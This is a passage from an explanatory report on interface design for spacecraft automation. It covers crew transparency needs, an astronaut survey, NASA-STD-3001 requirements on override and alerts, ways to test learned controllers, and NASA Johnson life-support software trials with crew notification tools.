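People can correct a system's assumptions only if the interface shows them. The robot in the supply-carrying experiment displayed its interpretation of what the soldiers around it were doing, so that they could notice if it was wrong. Similarly, the line "Forecast assumes four people asleep" lets an astronaut see that the forecast is too optimistic if somebody is already up and exercising.

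In 2018, Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues suggested adding a chat box so that users could type information to the system, but noted that this would require either extensive user training or software that could reliably interpret ordinary language. Software has since become much better at this, but it can still misunderstand, so it should show the crew its interpretation before acting on it. *Designing for Bi-Directional Transparency in Human-AI-Robot-Teaming* cites a 2019 analysis that listed further difficulties, including how to capture shared intentions and how to find a natural rhythm between sending information and asking for it.

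### Showing what is happening and explaining what happened

An astronaut may ask "why" for two different reasons. At 02:15 she needs to know that valve 3 is stuck, because this affects what she does next. The following afternoon she may want to know how the software distinguished a stuck valve from a blocked pipe, and whether she should trust its diagnosis next time.

Endsley's *Supporting Human-AI Teaming* distinguishes transparency from explanation by time and purpose. Transparency concerns the present and near future and supports situation awareness during the work. Explanation mostly concerns the past and helps people build a mental model, a general understanding of how the system works. Slides from October 2019 on the National Academies website make a similar distinction. They add that transparency belongs in the operator's interface, while an explanation is often separate from the system's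 actions.

The distinction helps designers decide where to put information. A short reason belongs on the main display while the software is switching units. A full account of the evidence can go in a log for someone to read when they have time. A crew with a good mental model can also make sense of a much shorter message. For example, an astronaut who understands how the beds alternate will see why a half-open valve matters without reading the line about venting air.

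Mental models can also go out of date. According to the 2019 slides, developers may update learning software every day, week or month, so training people once is not enough. A Mars crew might train on one version and receive another during the flight. After an update, the display would have to show them more about the system's reasons, at least until they had learned how the new version behaves.

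### Requirements from the airliner and the Mars ship

The Army model describes what a person needs to know about an agent but does not cover the specific jobs of a flight crew. Designers can find requirements for those jobs in *Comparison and synthesis of two aerospace case studies to develop human-autonomy teaming*, a 2023 Iowa State University paper by Tokadlı and Dorneich. The paper compares airliners flown by one pilot and a software co-pilot with spaceflight beyond low Earth orbit. In both cases the crew loses human help that it has today, either a second pilot or prompt advice from Mission Control.

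Neither kind of operation exists yet, so the researchers started from current practice. They studied documents and interviewed four licensed pilots and two former NASA astronauts. They then mapped how crews make decisions now and looked for where this process would break down without the help crews currently have. This produced 33 requirements for the airliner and 22 for the spacecraft. They tested prototypes with 20 pilots in a flight simulator and 44 participants in a computer simulation of a Mars station. After comparing the results with 12 papers published between 2019 and 2023, they arrived at 36 common requirements.

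About a dozen of the 36 concern what people can see of the system. The table gives the main ones in plain words, with an example from the invented night.

| What the crew must be able to see | In the carbon dioxide example |
|---|---|
| Reasons for the system's actions, decisions and changes | Valve 3 stopped half open |
| Cues to the system's current state | Unit 2 warming up |
| Tasks that people and the system share in a procedure | Software runs Unit 2; astronaut inspects valve 3 |
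| State of the vehicle and its surroundings, on request | Carbon dioxide trend for the past day |
| Reasons for moving a task between person and system | Valve needs inspection by hand |
| Relevant procedures, side by side if the system combines them | Valve repair and power-saving steps |
| What the system can and cannot do | It can switch units but cannot free a valve |
| Changes to who does what, for approval or information | Inspection passes to the crew |
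| A report on the situation, with regular updates | Messages at 02:15 and when Unit 2 takes over |

Tokadlı and Dorneich also require people and the system to monitor each other's actions and performance. In today's cockpit, pilots often confirm that a colleague has carried out a checklist step by watching the colleague's movements. Software makes no visible movements, so the interface has to show what the software is doing.

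The simulated Mars station offers some evidence on how to do that, from a comparison of two versions of an onboard assistant. One gave all its information through a single panel of text and speech. The other added graphical marks across the rest of the interface to show the assistant's actions. Participants reported that they were more aware of what the assistant was doing with the second version, and said the marks saved them from having to work it out. They solved problems faster with the marks when they were busy, but faster with the panel alone when they had little to do. On the Mars ship, this would mean showing the switch of units on the life-support diagram as well as in a list of messages.

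None of the requirements in the table explicitly calls for a forecast or its uncertainty, which belong to the third level of the Army model. A display could meet all of them without showing the astronaut that the cabin would reach its limit at 07:15 if Unit 2 failed to start. The original Army model, however, did not cover who does which task. A designer would do well to use both the requirements and the model.

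Tokadlı and Dorneich acknowledge that the requirements still need to be verified, validated, and tested in realistic missions. Only two astronauts took part in the interviews, and the prototypes tested the general approach without showing what each requirement contributes.

### What astronauts say they want

Anderson (2026) put the question to more potential users in her Colorado State University dissertation, *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Human-Rated Spacecraft Systems for Long Duration Spaceflight Missions*. She invited 73 people from NASA's astronaut office and 50 from its analog astronaut office to take a survey. Analog astronauts live and work in simulated missions on Earth. Of the 123 people invited, 27 began the survey and 25 finished it. Most of the 27 were analog astronauts, and eight had flown in space.

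The survey asked about AI in four situations, from routine checks to a micrometeorite hole in the hull. In one, which closely resembles the invented example, the main carbon dioxide scrubber fails, a backup starts, and the crew could use AI to diagnose and repair the fault.

Across the situations, the most popular role for AI was an assistant that carries out commands under supervision. None of the 25 people preferred fully autonomous AI for making decisions, and nearly all wanted a human override to be available at all times. Twenty-one of the 25 (84%) wanted the AI's decisions to be fully explainable, and all 25 wanted to take part in developing and training the system they would fly with.

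Anderson calculates a margin of error of about 17.6 percentage points either way, so the share of the whole group wanting full explanations could be as low as 66%, still a clear majority. But this calculation assumes a random sample, and the respondents volunteered. If people with strong views about AI were more likely to answer, the true figure could lie outside that range. The survey also recorded what people prefer and did not measure how well they work with a given display. Full explanations may have appealed to more respondents because the survey did not mention the time it takes to read them.

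The written comments are more useful for design because respondents raised such trade-offs themselves. One said crews need to understand what automation is doing or has done so that they can verify its actions or take over. Another wrote that speed often comes first in an emergency, but that once the systems are safe, it is important to know how they reached that state. A third suggested brief records during urgent decisions and fuller explanations afterwards. These comments closely fit Endsley's distinction.

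Others disagreed about how much explanation they needed. One would be more comfortable with a system shown to outperform people, even if it could not explain every decision. Another wanted developers to freeze the software before flight, so that the version aboard stayed the same as the one on the ground. That would keep the crew's mental model up to date but rule out improvements during a mission of two or three years.

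One respondent's answers about risk depended on whether the system could cause serious harm faster than a person could intervene. A display can help the crew judge this by showing how long they have to intervene. In the carbon dioxide example they have about five hours, but after a micrometeorite strike they might have only minutes.

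## What do NASA's standards require, and how can compliance be tested?

A company that builds a crewed spacecraft for NASA has to meet NASA's requirements, and the relevant ones are in two technical standards. The first is NASA-STD-3001, the Spaceflight Human-System Standard. Volume 1 covers crew health, and Volume 2 covers the design of everything crews live in and work with. NASA approved the current version of Volume 2, Revision F, on 14 July 2026 (NASA, 2026). Most of its 389 pages deal with subjects such as noise, food and spacesuits, but 14 requirements concern automated and robotic systems, and dozens more concern displays, alerts and fault information. The second standard, NASA-STD-8719.29, covers human-rating, which is NASA's certification that a spacecraft is fit to carry people.

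### Who has to comply

Volume 2 applies to all of NASA's human spaceflight programmes. It binds contractors only through their contracts, and international partners only through agreements with NASA.

Every requirement applies to a programme unless a NASA technical authority agrees that the destination, mission length or some other feature makes it inapplicable. A programme can also *tailor* a requirement (change it or seek relief from it) with formal approval from NASA's health and medical authority. For example, the programme for a capsule that stays near Earth might ask to leave some diagnostic data on the ground, but a Mars programme would have a much weaker case for doing so. A programme does not need a waiver if it meets the intent of a requirement in another way, such as by using an equivalent industry standard.

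The programme then writes its own detailed requirements and verifies them by test, analysis, demonstration or inspection. The health and medical authority must approve each verification or waiver before NASA certifies the vehicle. A particular spacecraft may therefore not meet every requirement in the standard. The standard's binding sentences use the word "shall", and the rationale after each one is only guidance.

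### Status, modes and reasons

Under requirement 10161, an automated system must show the operator its state (such as running, paused or faulted), health, configuration, and projected future state and mode. NASA gives the example of comparing battery power with the distance still to travel, including the uncertainty. NASA says people need this information to judge how much to trust the system and to be ready to take over.

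Under Requirement 10162, the system must notify the operator of mode changes in any safety-critical operation. This is meant to prevent mode confusion like that on Apollo 10. In the rationale, NASA recommends notifying the operator before the change and again when it happens. Under Requirement 10164, the system must indicate whether a person or the system is expected to perform an operation at a given time. NASA explains that delays by human operators have caused close calls in spaceflight.

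The system must also record its performance and make the data available to the crew and the ground (10163), because past trends help people understand current events. In the slow valve example from the first section, this record would at least let an astronaut find out when the trouble began.

Three requirements cover decision aids, systems that help people choose what to do. The aids must explain their reasoning and the consequences of possible actions (10170), so that the operator can make an informed decision. They must notify the operator when they can't solve a problem (10171), so that the crew can supply more information or call the ground. The operator decides when to use them (10169), because the operator is supposed to stay in control.

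Software that switches carbon dioxide units by itself may not count as a decision aid. However, requirement 10150 makes the display rules in Appendix F compulsory, and those rules require any system that provides decisions or recommendations to explain them. The appendix also forbids messages that make software sound like a person, so "Valve 3 did not respond" would be acceptable but "I think valve 3 is stuck" would not. In the same appendix, NASA says only that designers "should" show whether the crew, the software or a remote operator is commanding a system, which means that nobody formally verifies whether they do.

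### Faults and alerts

The system must alert the crew when critical equipment fails or goes outside its limits (9052), so that they can recognise the failure quickly. When equipment that the crew maintains malfunctions, they must get live sensor data, possible faults and their locations, normal readings, troubleshooting steps and recommended repairs (9122). They must also have decision aids suited to the expertise that all crew members share (9124), and a way to check that a repair worked (9125). NASA justifies the last three requirements by the loss of real-time help from the ground. Even the short communication delay on the Moon makes it harder for controllers to oversee a repair.

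Displays must mark data that is out of date, missing or unknown (10020), so that people don't misread the system's state. The Shuttle crew whose display showed an old position for the station's robotic arm needed such a mark.

Requirements 10114 and 10175 set five levels of alert. If several alerts go off at once, the system announces the most serious one first, to focus the crew's attention on it.

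| Priority | Alert | Light | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emergency: fire | Flashing red | Siren, then speech giving the location |
| 2 | Emergency: other, such as pressure loss | Flashing red | Klaxon, then speech giving the problem and location |
| 3 | Warning: act now, because it could threaten life or the mission | Red | Two alternating tones, then speech |
| 4 | Caution: needs attention, but not at once | Yellow | Repeated one-second tone |
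| 5 | Advisory: routine or minor event | Blue | Optional double beep |

An alert's level matters a great deal when software has already responded to the fault. Crews can silence advisory tones during sleep. If designers had classed the night-time switch to the backup carbon dioxide unit as an advisory because the software was handling it, the whole crew might have slept through it.

The first burst of an alarm is 10 decibels quieter than the rest (10176), to avoid startling people. The crew can also *suppress* or *inhibit* alerts. Suppressing an alert (10177) stops the light and sound, but the system still displays a message and logs the event. This suits repeated false alarms whose cause is still under investigation. Inhibiting an alert (10155) stops the system from monitoring that condition, which suits equipment that is out of service. Because people may forget an inhibited alert and miss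 a real hazard, the system must remind them which alerts are inhibited (10156) and let them turn alerts back on (10154).

### Override and manual control

Most of the remaining automation requirements concern who can stop, change or take over a system.

| Number | Requirement | NASA's rationale |
|---|---|---|
| 10165 | The operator can safely override or shut down the system | It may present a risk, and people must keep ultimate control |
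| 10166 | The operator can change its settings within safe limits | People must stay in control |
| 10168 | The operator can safely take over if it fails | People need evidence to choose a safe action |
| 10172 | It protects itself or asks the operator to take over if it passes a safety threshold | The transfer must minimise harm to people and vehicle |
| 10173 | It stays safe if the operator does not take over when asked | A failed transfer must not leave a degraded system in an unsafe state |
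| 10174 | Only a person can start an autonomous robot, or restart it after an emergency stop | People must authorise the restart |

These requirements do not apply when events move too fast for a person to intervene successfully.

Under Appendix F, the display must describe the consequences of an override or shutdown before carrying it out. That requirement would not have settled Wilmore's worry on Starliner about regaining manual control. The rationale for 10164 recommends, but does not require, procedures that specify the system's state before and after a transfer of control in either direction.

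NASA-STD-8719.29, the human-rating standard for crewed deep-space systems, covers the ability to run critical functions without help from Earth and the crew's ability to monitor the spacecraft and control it manually. NASA-STD-3001 adds limits on how hard manual flying may be, which pilots rate on the Cooper-Harper scale from 1 (best) to 10. NASA requires a rating of 1 to 3 when manual control is the main method or when only the automation has failed (10004), and allows 4 to 6 when flight controls or displays have failed (5052). Starliner showed that pilots need to understand the automation even when a spacecraft handles well, so the requirements on status and modes still matter.

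### What changed between 2023 and 2026

Most of the requirements above date from Revision D, which NASA approved in September 2023 (NASA, 2023). It deleted ten older requirements from the section on automated and robotic systems and added the current 14. It also added most of the requirements on fault information and on managing alerts.

NASA has made no material changes to those 14 since then, according to the change log in Revision F. In the chapter on crew interfaces, it revised only the three requirements on enabling, inhibiting and suppressing alerts. The one new requirement in 2026 concerns Martian dust.

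The 14 requirements apply to artificial intelligence and machine learning, although neither the requirements nor their rationales mention them. NASA defines automation broadly as the use of machines or computers to perform tasks, so a neural network that controls the cabin air has to meet the same requirements as a timer.

### Testing one requirement with people

To verify that a carbon dioxide unit meets requirement 10162, on notice of mode changes, a tester could trigger a mode change and check that a message appears. But people can miss a message, as the Turkish Airlines pilots did, so the tester also needs to find out whether people notice this one and act on it correctly.

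Requirement 10162 has no pass mark for this, but requirement 10002 limits the errors an interface may cause. It allows no errors that could lead to catastrophe. Each person may get at most 5% of the steps in a task wrong, and at most 10% of people may make the same error.

The following test and its results are invented. Ten people train on the unit until they reach a set standard. Each then works through a 20-step procedure in a simulator while doing other tasks. Partway through, a valve sticks and the unit goes into standby. At step 8, each person has to confirm the unit's mode before choosing a repair, and three of the ten report that the unit is still running.

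Each of those three people made one error in 20 steps, or 5%, which is within the limit for individuals. But 30% of the group made the same error, so the interface fails. The designers have to make the notice more prominent and run the test again. If one person had made an error that could have vented the cabin's air, the team would have had to find the root cause, correct it to NASA's satisfaction and repeat the test.

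A poor design can also pass a small test by luck. If a quarter of all astronauts would make the mistake at step 8, a test with ten people would have about a 24% chance of finding at most one error. More participants would make the result more reliable, but few people have an astronaut's training.

The tester can collect three more measures in the same session:

- **Workload (5007).** Participants use the ten-point Bedford scale. The limit is 3 for normal tasks and 6 when the system is degraded, as it is here.
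- **Usability (10001).** They rate eight statements from 1 to 5, and the average score must be at least 85 out of 100. Someone who gives the second-best answer to every statement produces a score of only 75. To reach 85, a person who never goes lower than second-best has to give the best answer to at least four of the eight.
- **Situation awareness (5006).** She can freeze the simulation and question participants, which NASA suggests without setting a minimum score.

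NASA requires programmes to run tests with people throughout design (3101), because changes are cheaper early on. They must also analyse what each task involves (3006) and what errors people might make (3102), which helps testers choose scenarios.

### From computer simulation to flight

The test above checks the interface, but engineers also have to test the automated system itself. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes a "trust gap" that limits this testing. Operators allow few tests because they do not trust these systems enough, and without the tests they have little reason to trust them.

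Traditional tests often feed software recorded data. Such tests show that the software runs on the spacecraft's computer, but its decisions cannot affect what happens next. Hobbs and colleagues recommend closed-loop tests, in which each decision changes the simulated spacecraft and the software has to respond to the result. Their tests become more realistic in stages, and a technology moves up NASA's readiness scale as it passes through these stages. The scale runs from 1 for a basic principle to 9 for a system proven in flight.

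The framework covers how a system reasons and acts but leaves collaboration and interaction to future work, so a high readiness level does not show that a crew can follow what the system is doing. A programme could fill this gap by adding a crew test at each stage, as in the last column.

| Stage | What is real | What it tests | Possible crew test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulation | Nothing | Basic performance and rare cases, over many runs | Can people predict its next action? |
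| Detailed simulation | Nothing, but the models match spacecraft data | Interactions between subsystems | Can people explain an unexpected action? |
| Processor in the loop | Flight computer | Timing, and behaviour on that computer | Do notices arrive early enough? |
| Hardware in the loop | Computer, sensors and moving parts | Performance with real components | Do people notice faults that testers introduce? |
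| Robotic emulation | Robots or low-friction platforms that copy the spacecraft's motion | Response to real noise and disturbances | Can people tell a normal correction from a fault? |
| Flight | Everything | Performance in space | Do the earlier results hold? |

The hardware stage may be the most valuable for crew tests, because testers can make a real sensor or motor fail and see whether people work out what happened. Hobbs and colleagues suggest introducing faults at this stage but had not yet done so themselves.

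### When the system has learned its behaviour

The framework's test case is a neural network that controls which way a spacecraft points. It learned by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions in thousands or millions of simulations and receives rewards for good results. Hobbs and colleagues note that such a network usually doesn't change after training and gives the same output for the same input, so testers can repeat a run exactly. However, nobody wrote the network's behaviour down as rules, and mathematical methods for proving what a network will do work only for small problems over short periods.

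Some requirements are no harder to verify for a learned system than for conventional software. A tester can check the override (10165) by using it. For safety thresholds (10172), engineers can add a separate guardrail that checks the network's commands against fixed limits and steps in when a command falls outside them. They can test the guardrail without understanding the network. But each time it steps in, control passes from one piece of software to another, and the crew may need to be notified of that too.

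Requirement 10171, on problems beyond a decision aid's ability, is much harder to test. If a rule-based aid recognises 40 faults, a tester can simulate all 40, then try others and check that the aid reports no match. A learned aid may have no such list and may give a confident guess for an unfamiliar fault. Even if it correctly flags all 50 unfamiliar faults in a test, it could still miss up to about 6% of similar faults, at the usual 95% confidence level. The test is also weak evidence of how the aid would handle faults unlike those 50. Hobbs and colleagues propose "watchdog" software that monitors activity inside the neural network for signs that its performance is about to degrade. The watchdog would also need testing on unfamiliar faults.

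To test explanations (10170) from a rule-based aid, the tester can compare the reason on the screen with the rule that the software applied. Explanations are harder to test when the aid uses machine learning, because it can display a plausible reason that had no influence on its recommendation. One check is to change the stated cause in the simulator. If the displayed reason is a high valve temperature, the tester can lower the temperature and see whether the recommendation changes.

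Forecasts (10161) are difficult to test because a network that works in simulation may behave differently with real sensors and motors. If engineers use the same simulation to train the network and to generate the forecast on the crew's display, both could be wrong in the same way, and a test in that simulation would not reveal the error. The tester has to compare forecasts with what happens on real hardware.

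When a network fails at a later stage, engineers may improve the simulation and retrain the network. The new version may respond differently in situations where participants in earlier crew tests had learned to predict its responses, so the programme would have to repeat those tests too.

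## How can the crew catch up on what the system did and know who is in control?

On a Mars mission, life support will run continuously for two or three years, and most of the time nobody will be watching its displays, unlike in most interface tests. An astronaut who returns to the displays after eight hours has to find out what the software did while she was away. Before she touches a valve, she also has to know whether the software or a crewmate is about to move it.

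Engineers at NASA's Johnson Space Center faced both problems in the 1990s, when they began using software to control experimental air and water systems. They wanted to replace constant watching with *supervisory monitoring*, in which people check an automated system occasionally and step in only when needed. Schreckenghost, Thronesbery and colleagues acknowledge in *Intelligent Control of Life Support for Space Missions* that this can leave people unaware of what the system is doing and out of practice.

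### Two long tests of life support

In 1997 four people lived in a sealed habitat at NASA's Johnson Space Center for 91 days. Wheat in a separate chamber turned carbon dioxide into enough oxygen for one of them, and chemical equipment supplied oxygen for the other three. Software controlled the flow of both gases between the chambers, the storage tanks and an incinerator, which burned the crew's solid waste every four days during part of the test. The software ran continuously from 6 October to 19 December.

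In earlier tests, engineers watched the data and adjusted settings by hand in two eight-hour shifts a day. With one person per shift, that would come to 112 hours a week. In 1997, normal operation took six to eight hours a week, over 90% less. But each incineration took another six hours of staff time, and each planting and harvest took three. A week with two incinerations would have needed 18 to 20 hours, still over 80% less.

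The remaining work included calibrating sensors, copying data logs and tuning the control settings. In *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars*, Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues describe what appears to be the same test and report that the four crew members also spent about an hour and a half a day on maintenance and repair, even with engineers on call around the clock. The test is good evidence that software can take over routine control. It provides little evidence of how well a crew inside the habitat could supervise the software, because engineers in a control room outside did that.

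The second test, of water recovery, lasted much longer and had no crew. Four subsystems turned wastewater into drinking water. Microbes removed organic matter and ammonia, membranes filtered out salts, an evaporator recovered water from the leftover brine, and a final unit removed the remaining contaminants with resin beds and ultraviolet lamps. The software managed about 200 sensors, pumps, valves and other devices. Engineers took turns being on duty for a week, and the one on duty checked the system remotely three or four times a day, including weekends.

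*Intelligent Control of A Water Recovery System* (Bonasso, Kortenkamp and Thronesbery, 2003) reports that the software ran unattended for 6,684 of 6,768 hours (98.75%). The total is 282 days, which fits the main series of trials from March to December 2001, although Schreckenghost and colleagues describe this as a 12-month test.

The other 1.25% came to 84 hours, and the timing of such gaps mattered because the microbes died after five or six hours without fresh water. During preparations in 2000, a failing power supply repeatedly reset the control computers, which set the pump speeds to zero. When this happened after the last check at about 11 pm, staff arrived in the morning to find the microbes dead. After the first failure, growing new colonies took two weeks. The water team put people on watch around the clock, and then ran the equipment by hand. Even after engineers replaced the power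 supply, the team kept the night shifts until the software caught a real fault, a failed pump. One success is weak evidence of reliability, but the team at least saw the software handle a fault before relying on it again.

### What each tier of the software can report

Both tests used the same control software, called 3T because it has three tiers that run at the same time. The table gives the pace of each tier, according to *Situation Awareness of Onboard System Autonomy* by Schreckenghost, Thronesbery and Hudson.

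| Tier | What it does | How often it acts | What it can report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Schedules tasks to fit time limits and supplies of water or oxygen | Every few minutes | What is due next, and how the plan has changed |
| Sequencer | Breaks each task into steps that suit the current conditions, and tries another method if one fails | Every 30 seconds | Which step is under way, what failed and what it tried instead |
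| Skill manager | Operates individual devices and reads sensors | Every second | Commands, sensor readings, and whether each device responded |

One job in the water test involved all three tiers. Some of the microbes lived in a film on the inside of eight long tubes. The film could block the tubes as it thickened, so staff had to blast air through each one to strip some of it off. They were coming in at night and on weekends to do this, and eventually couldn't keep up. About halfway through the test, they asked the control engineers to automate the job.

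The engineers added a scheduler to the planner tier. Once an hour, it ranked the tubes by their need for cleaning, based on each tube's pressure relative to its limit and the time since its last cleaning. The sequencer then raised the air flow through the chosen tube for a set period, and the skill manager drove the pumps and read the pressures. By the end of the test, the software was cleaning one tube an hour, day and night.

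An engineer with only the skill manager's data would have seen the air flow in one tube jump to maximum for no apparent reason. The sequencer's report shows that a cleaning is under way, and the planner's shows why that tube was chosen and which one is next. The engineers put the cleaning schedule on the display for this subsystem, where staff could also change the pressure limits.

For most of the test, however, the remote displays mainly showed information from the skill manager. Bonasso and colleagues write that information from the upper tiers would have been more valuable, but they lacked the resources to add much of it. Near the end, they put the sequencer's log on a web page for two weeks. No important anomaly occurred then, so the trial could not show whether the log helped people diagnose faults remotely. Engineers in the laboratory had regularly used the same log to diagnose faults.

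Each tier also has to report when it loses contact with another. About every six weeks, a corrupted data packet stopped the sequencer. About an hour later, the program that carried messages between the tiers failed too, crashing the skill managers and displays. These failures always happened between the 11 pm check and the arrival of the morning staff. The pumps and valves stayed at their last settings. In one failure, a pump emptied a tank and pushed air into the resin beds. In another, the filtering unit drew air into its membranes and ruined them.

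The engineers then gave each skill manager a timer. If a manager received nothing from the sequencer for five minutes, it put its subsystem into a safe state. The displays also began to show how long the two tiers had been out of contact. Without that information, a frozen display can look much like one for an idle system.

### Turning device data into an account of events

Dorais and colleagues imagine a crew on Mars who begin each day by reviewing what life support did overnight. Reading several hundred valve commands would take all morning, so Schreckenghost and colleagues built displays that translate the software's records into terms people use.

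The simplest translation replaces a device code with a familiar name, so that "v0102" becomes "blower valve". Another groups several device states into a named mode. For example, if the air and water have stopped flowing and the lamps are off, the display can show that the final water unit has shut down safely, so the reader doesn't have to work this out from the separate readings.

The interface should also show each action's intended effect and side effects. For example, turning on a fan moves air but also makes the cabin noisier. An astronaut who wakes to an unfamiliar hum can then check whether the software caused it, instead of searching for a broken motor.

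Finally, the interface should show the planned activities next to what the software did, because a list of completed actions doesn't show which planned actions were missed. If the plan called for cleaning tube 5 at 14:00 and the record next to it is blank, the astronaut can see at once that something went wrong.

Schreckenghost and colleagues put these translations in the interface because the control software works without them. It can operate v0102, for example, without a record of what people call it. A drawback is that somebody has to keep two descriptions of the same equipment in agreement. If an update changes what the software does in a mode but not the mode's description on the screen, the crew will read a description that is clear but wrong.

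By 2004 the Johnson team had built a viewer that presented a complicated event as an outline. For a safe shutdown of the final water unit, the top level listed the stopped flow, the lamps going off, and a fall in either air flow or water pressure. An engineer who only wanted to know that the unit was safe could stop there. Others could open each item to see the events behind it, and then the sensor data behind those events. The viewer used black text for events that had occurred and grey for those that could have occurred but had not. In one shutdown, the data showed that the water pressure had dropped about seven minutes before the air flow.

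An outline like this depends on what the system has stored. In the water test, cleaning the filter membranes took no more than four minutes, but the log recorded data only every five minutes, so it missed many cleanings. To count them, the engineer would have had to search days of data recorded every 15 seconds. The control team wrote a small program that searched this data and marked in each five-minute entry whether a cleaning had occurred. Designers of a crew's morning summary will have to look for other brief events that their logs might miss.

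Some changes are too slow to notice in a single night. Sensors drifted during the water test, and a blower and a pump wore out over months. In a later test, the team recorded daily figures for the final water unit, such as its average power use and how full its resin beds were. Schreckenghost, Bonasso and colleagues note in *Human-Agent Teams for Extended Control Operations in Space* that software has trouble interpreting such trends because their meaning depends on the situation. Rising pressure in a tube could mean a thickening film, a drifting sensor or a change someone made upstream. The engineers needed about six months, roughly the length of the journey to Mars, to learn to tell such problems apart.

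### Who receives a notice, and how intrusive it is

Remote checks reduced the workload, but a fault that occurs just after a check goes unnoticed until the next one. If checks are six hours apart and faults occur at random, the average delay in noticing a fault is three hours. The Johnson team addressed this with Distributed Collaboration and Interaction (DCI), a set of programs that could notify people of events as they happened. DCI gives each team member a personal assistant program, called Ariel, that exchanges information with the control software and the other members' assistants.

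The team designed several services for Ariel in 2002 but did not complete all of them.

| Service | Purpose | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Choose who receives a notice, when and by what means | Daily use from 2004 |
| Task tracking | Keep schedules current and reassign urgent jobs | Daily use from 2004, mainly for repairs |
| Location | Show where people are and whether they are logged in | Daily use from 2004 |
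| Command authorization | Prevent people from issuing conflicting commands | Working version for four jobs in 2004 |
| Temporary alerts and procedure changes | Let a person watch for a particular event or alter a procedure for a while | In the 2002 design but not its first prototype |
| Interruption handling | Help people return to what they were doing | In the 2002 design but not its first prototype |

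The notification service checks each event against rules that determine whether it matters to a person's current role. If it does, the rules set how soon to deliver the notice, how strongly to draw attention to it, and which channel to use. The service can deliver a notice immediately, hold it until the person is available, or send it straight to the archive. The notice can take over the person's attention, appear at the edge of it, or arrive with no emphasis. The channel depends partly on whether the person is logged in. For example, an urgent notice might appear on the screen of someone who is logged in but go to the pager of someone who is not.

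On the hypothetical Mars ship with the stuck valve, DCI might wake the astronaut on duty at once, leave a message for the other three to read at breakfast, and archive a routine notice that a water tank is full. If she swaps duties with a crewmate, he gets the urgent notices from then on. NASA's five alert levels set the light and sound for each kind of event, whereas DCI's rules also depend on who is responsible and where they are. Users can add their own preferences, but these cannot override the organisation's rules, so an astronaut could not opt out of being woken by a life-support alarm during her week on duty.

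An interruption also affects the task already under way. Suppose the astronaut is replacing a water filter when a notice calls her to the carbon dioxide unit. In the 2002 design, the software would mark the filter job as unfinished, add the new task to her schedule, remind her of deadlines and help her return to the filter afterwards. The version engineers used in 2004 could add a repair to the responsible person's schedule and offer it to a backup if that person did not respond. The developers were also working on a way for people to correct the software when it wrongly recorded a job as complete. Without a correction, the planner would not schedule anyone to finish a half-fitted filter that had been recorded as complete.

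### A year of use by engineers

The Johnson team used DCI from January 2004 during a year-long test of the final water unit. The users were control engineers who, like a crew, had other jobs to do. One was the first to respond for the week, another was the backup, and a third, the coordinator, knew the control software best. Several had written the software, so they understood it far better than most astronauts would.

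In *Distributed Operations among Human-Agent Teams for Testing Crew Water Recovery Systems*, Schreckenghost, Martin and colleagues describe the first real emergency, which came on 28 January. At 5:30 am the control software lost communication and stopped, and DCI paged the engineer on duty. His pager's battery was dead, so he didn't find out until he got to work at nine. Other staff had arrived earlier and seen the problem, but they didn't phone him because they assumed he had received the page. Afterwards every control engineer was given a pager, and the team reminded staff to phone even if DCI had already sent a page.

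Extra pagers did not solve the problem because, over the year, engineers who had no other use for a pager forgot to carry it, charge it or switch it on. Some heard of an anomaly as much as ten hours late. The team planned to try mobile phones. A crew living next to its equipment can rely on cabin alarms, but the same problem could arise with a headset or tablet that an astronaut rarely needs. DCI also could not detect whether a person had received a page, so a similar system should request an acknowledgement and contact someone else if none arrives.

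The engineers also ran two drills with simulated faults in March 2004. They scheduled the second for a time when the engineer on duty was in an important meeting and the backup was off site, without telling either of them when the fault would occur. The two still resolved it in about an hour. The drill also showed that the pager messages made little sense without the rest of the information in DCI.

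*Multi-Agent System for Managing Human Activities in Space Operations* (Schreckenghost and Bonasso, 2006) covers 20 months of operation and reports that DCI cut the time engineers took to respond to anomalies from as much as ten hours in previous tests to less than an hour. This is hard to reconcile with the pager failures, which caused delays of up to ten hours while DCI was in use. The figure of less than an hour may apply only when the notice got through, or to a later period with better equipment. The comparison also sets the longest delay in earlier tests against a later result from a different test. Prompt notices very probably saved time compared with checks every few hours, but these figures do not give a reliable estimate of how much.

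Response time also differs from situation awareness, since an engineer can reach the equipment within an hour and still misunderstand the fault. The engineers said they relied on DCI to follow the test, but none of these accounts includes a measurement of what they knew at a given moment.

### How people learn what their crewmates have done

During the 2001 water test, engineers used phone and email to tell each other about manual work. DCI added a group display that showed each person's role, location and schedule. The display soon helped engineers recognise false alarms. When the coordinator worked on the control system in the laboratory, he sometimes triggered the lost-communication warning. The engineer on duty learned to check the display before responding and, if the coordinator was in the laboratory, to phone him first. Two of the three lost-communication warnings between January and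 April 2004 were false.

Manual work is harder for software to track than for people. If an astronaut closes a valve from a screen, the software has a record of the command, but if she turns it by hand, there may be no sensor to register the change. Schreckenghost and colleagues suggest that the software could look for an effect in the sensor data, infer from her location that she has probably started the job, or ask her to confirm that she has finished. Location is the weakest evidence, because she may have gone to the right compartment for another reason. Confirmation is better but gives her one more thing to do.

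If the software can follow the work, it can also catch mistakes. In the imagined day on Mars, an astronaut changes the wick in the water evaporator, and the software warns her if she hasn't turned the evaporator off first. A crewmate at the other end of the ship could use the same information to find out why the evaporator has stopped.

### Handing over control to recalibrate a sensor

Control authority is the right to command a piece of equipment at a given moment. Adjustable autonomy is the ability to move tasks between people and an automated system while the system is running. Dorais and colleagues point out that many systems offer only a choice between fully automatic and fully manual operation. For most maintenance, an astronaut needs to take over one task and leave the rest running.

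The invented case below combines a hazard that Schreckenghost and colleagues describe with a procedure from *Augmenting Automated Control Software to Interact with Multiple Humans* (Martin, Schreckenghost and Bonasso, 2004).

A ship grows wheat in a sealed chamber. When the oxygen level rises too high, software removes some oxygen and stores it for the crew. The oxygen sensor has drifted, and an astronaut has to recalibrate it. During calibration, the sensor will give high readings that don't reflect the air in the chamber. If the software acted on them, it would remove oxygen when there was no excess.

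1. The astronaut selects the calibration from a list and requests control of the chamber's oxygen system.
2. The software uses a stored model of the procedure to find which equipment the job affects. It checks that nobody else has control of that equipment, and lists the settings that need to change.
3. It grants her control, takes the sensor offline and suspends oxygen removal. If she has to turn a valve by hand, it prompts her and waits for her to confirm.
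4. She calibrates the sensor. The software continues to monitor the chamber's temperature, pressure and carbon dioxide, and to issue warnings about them.
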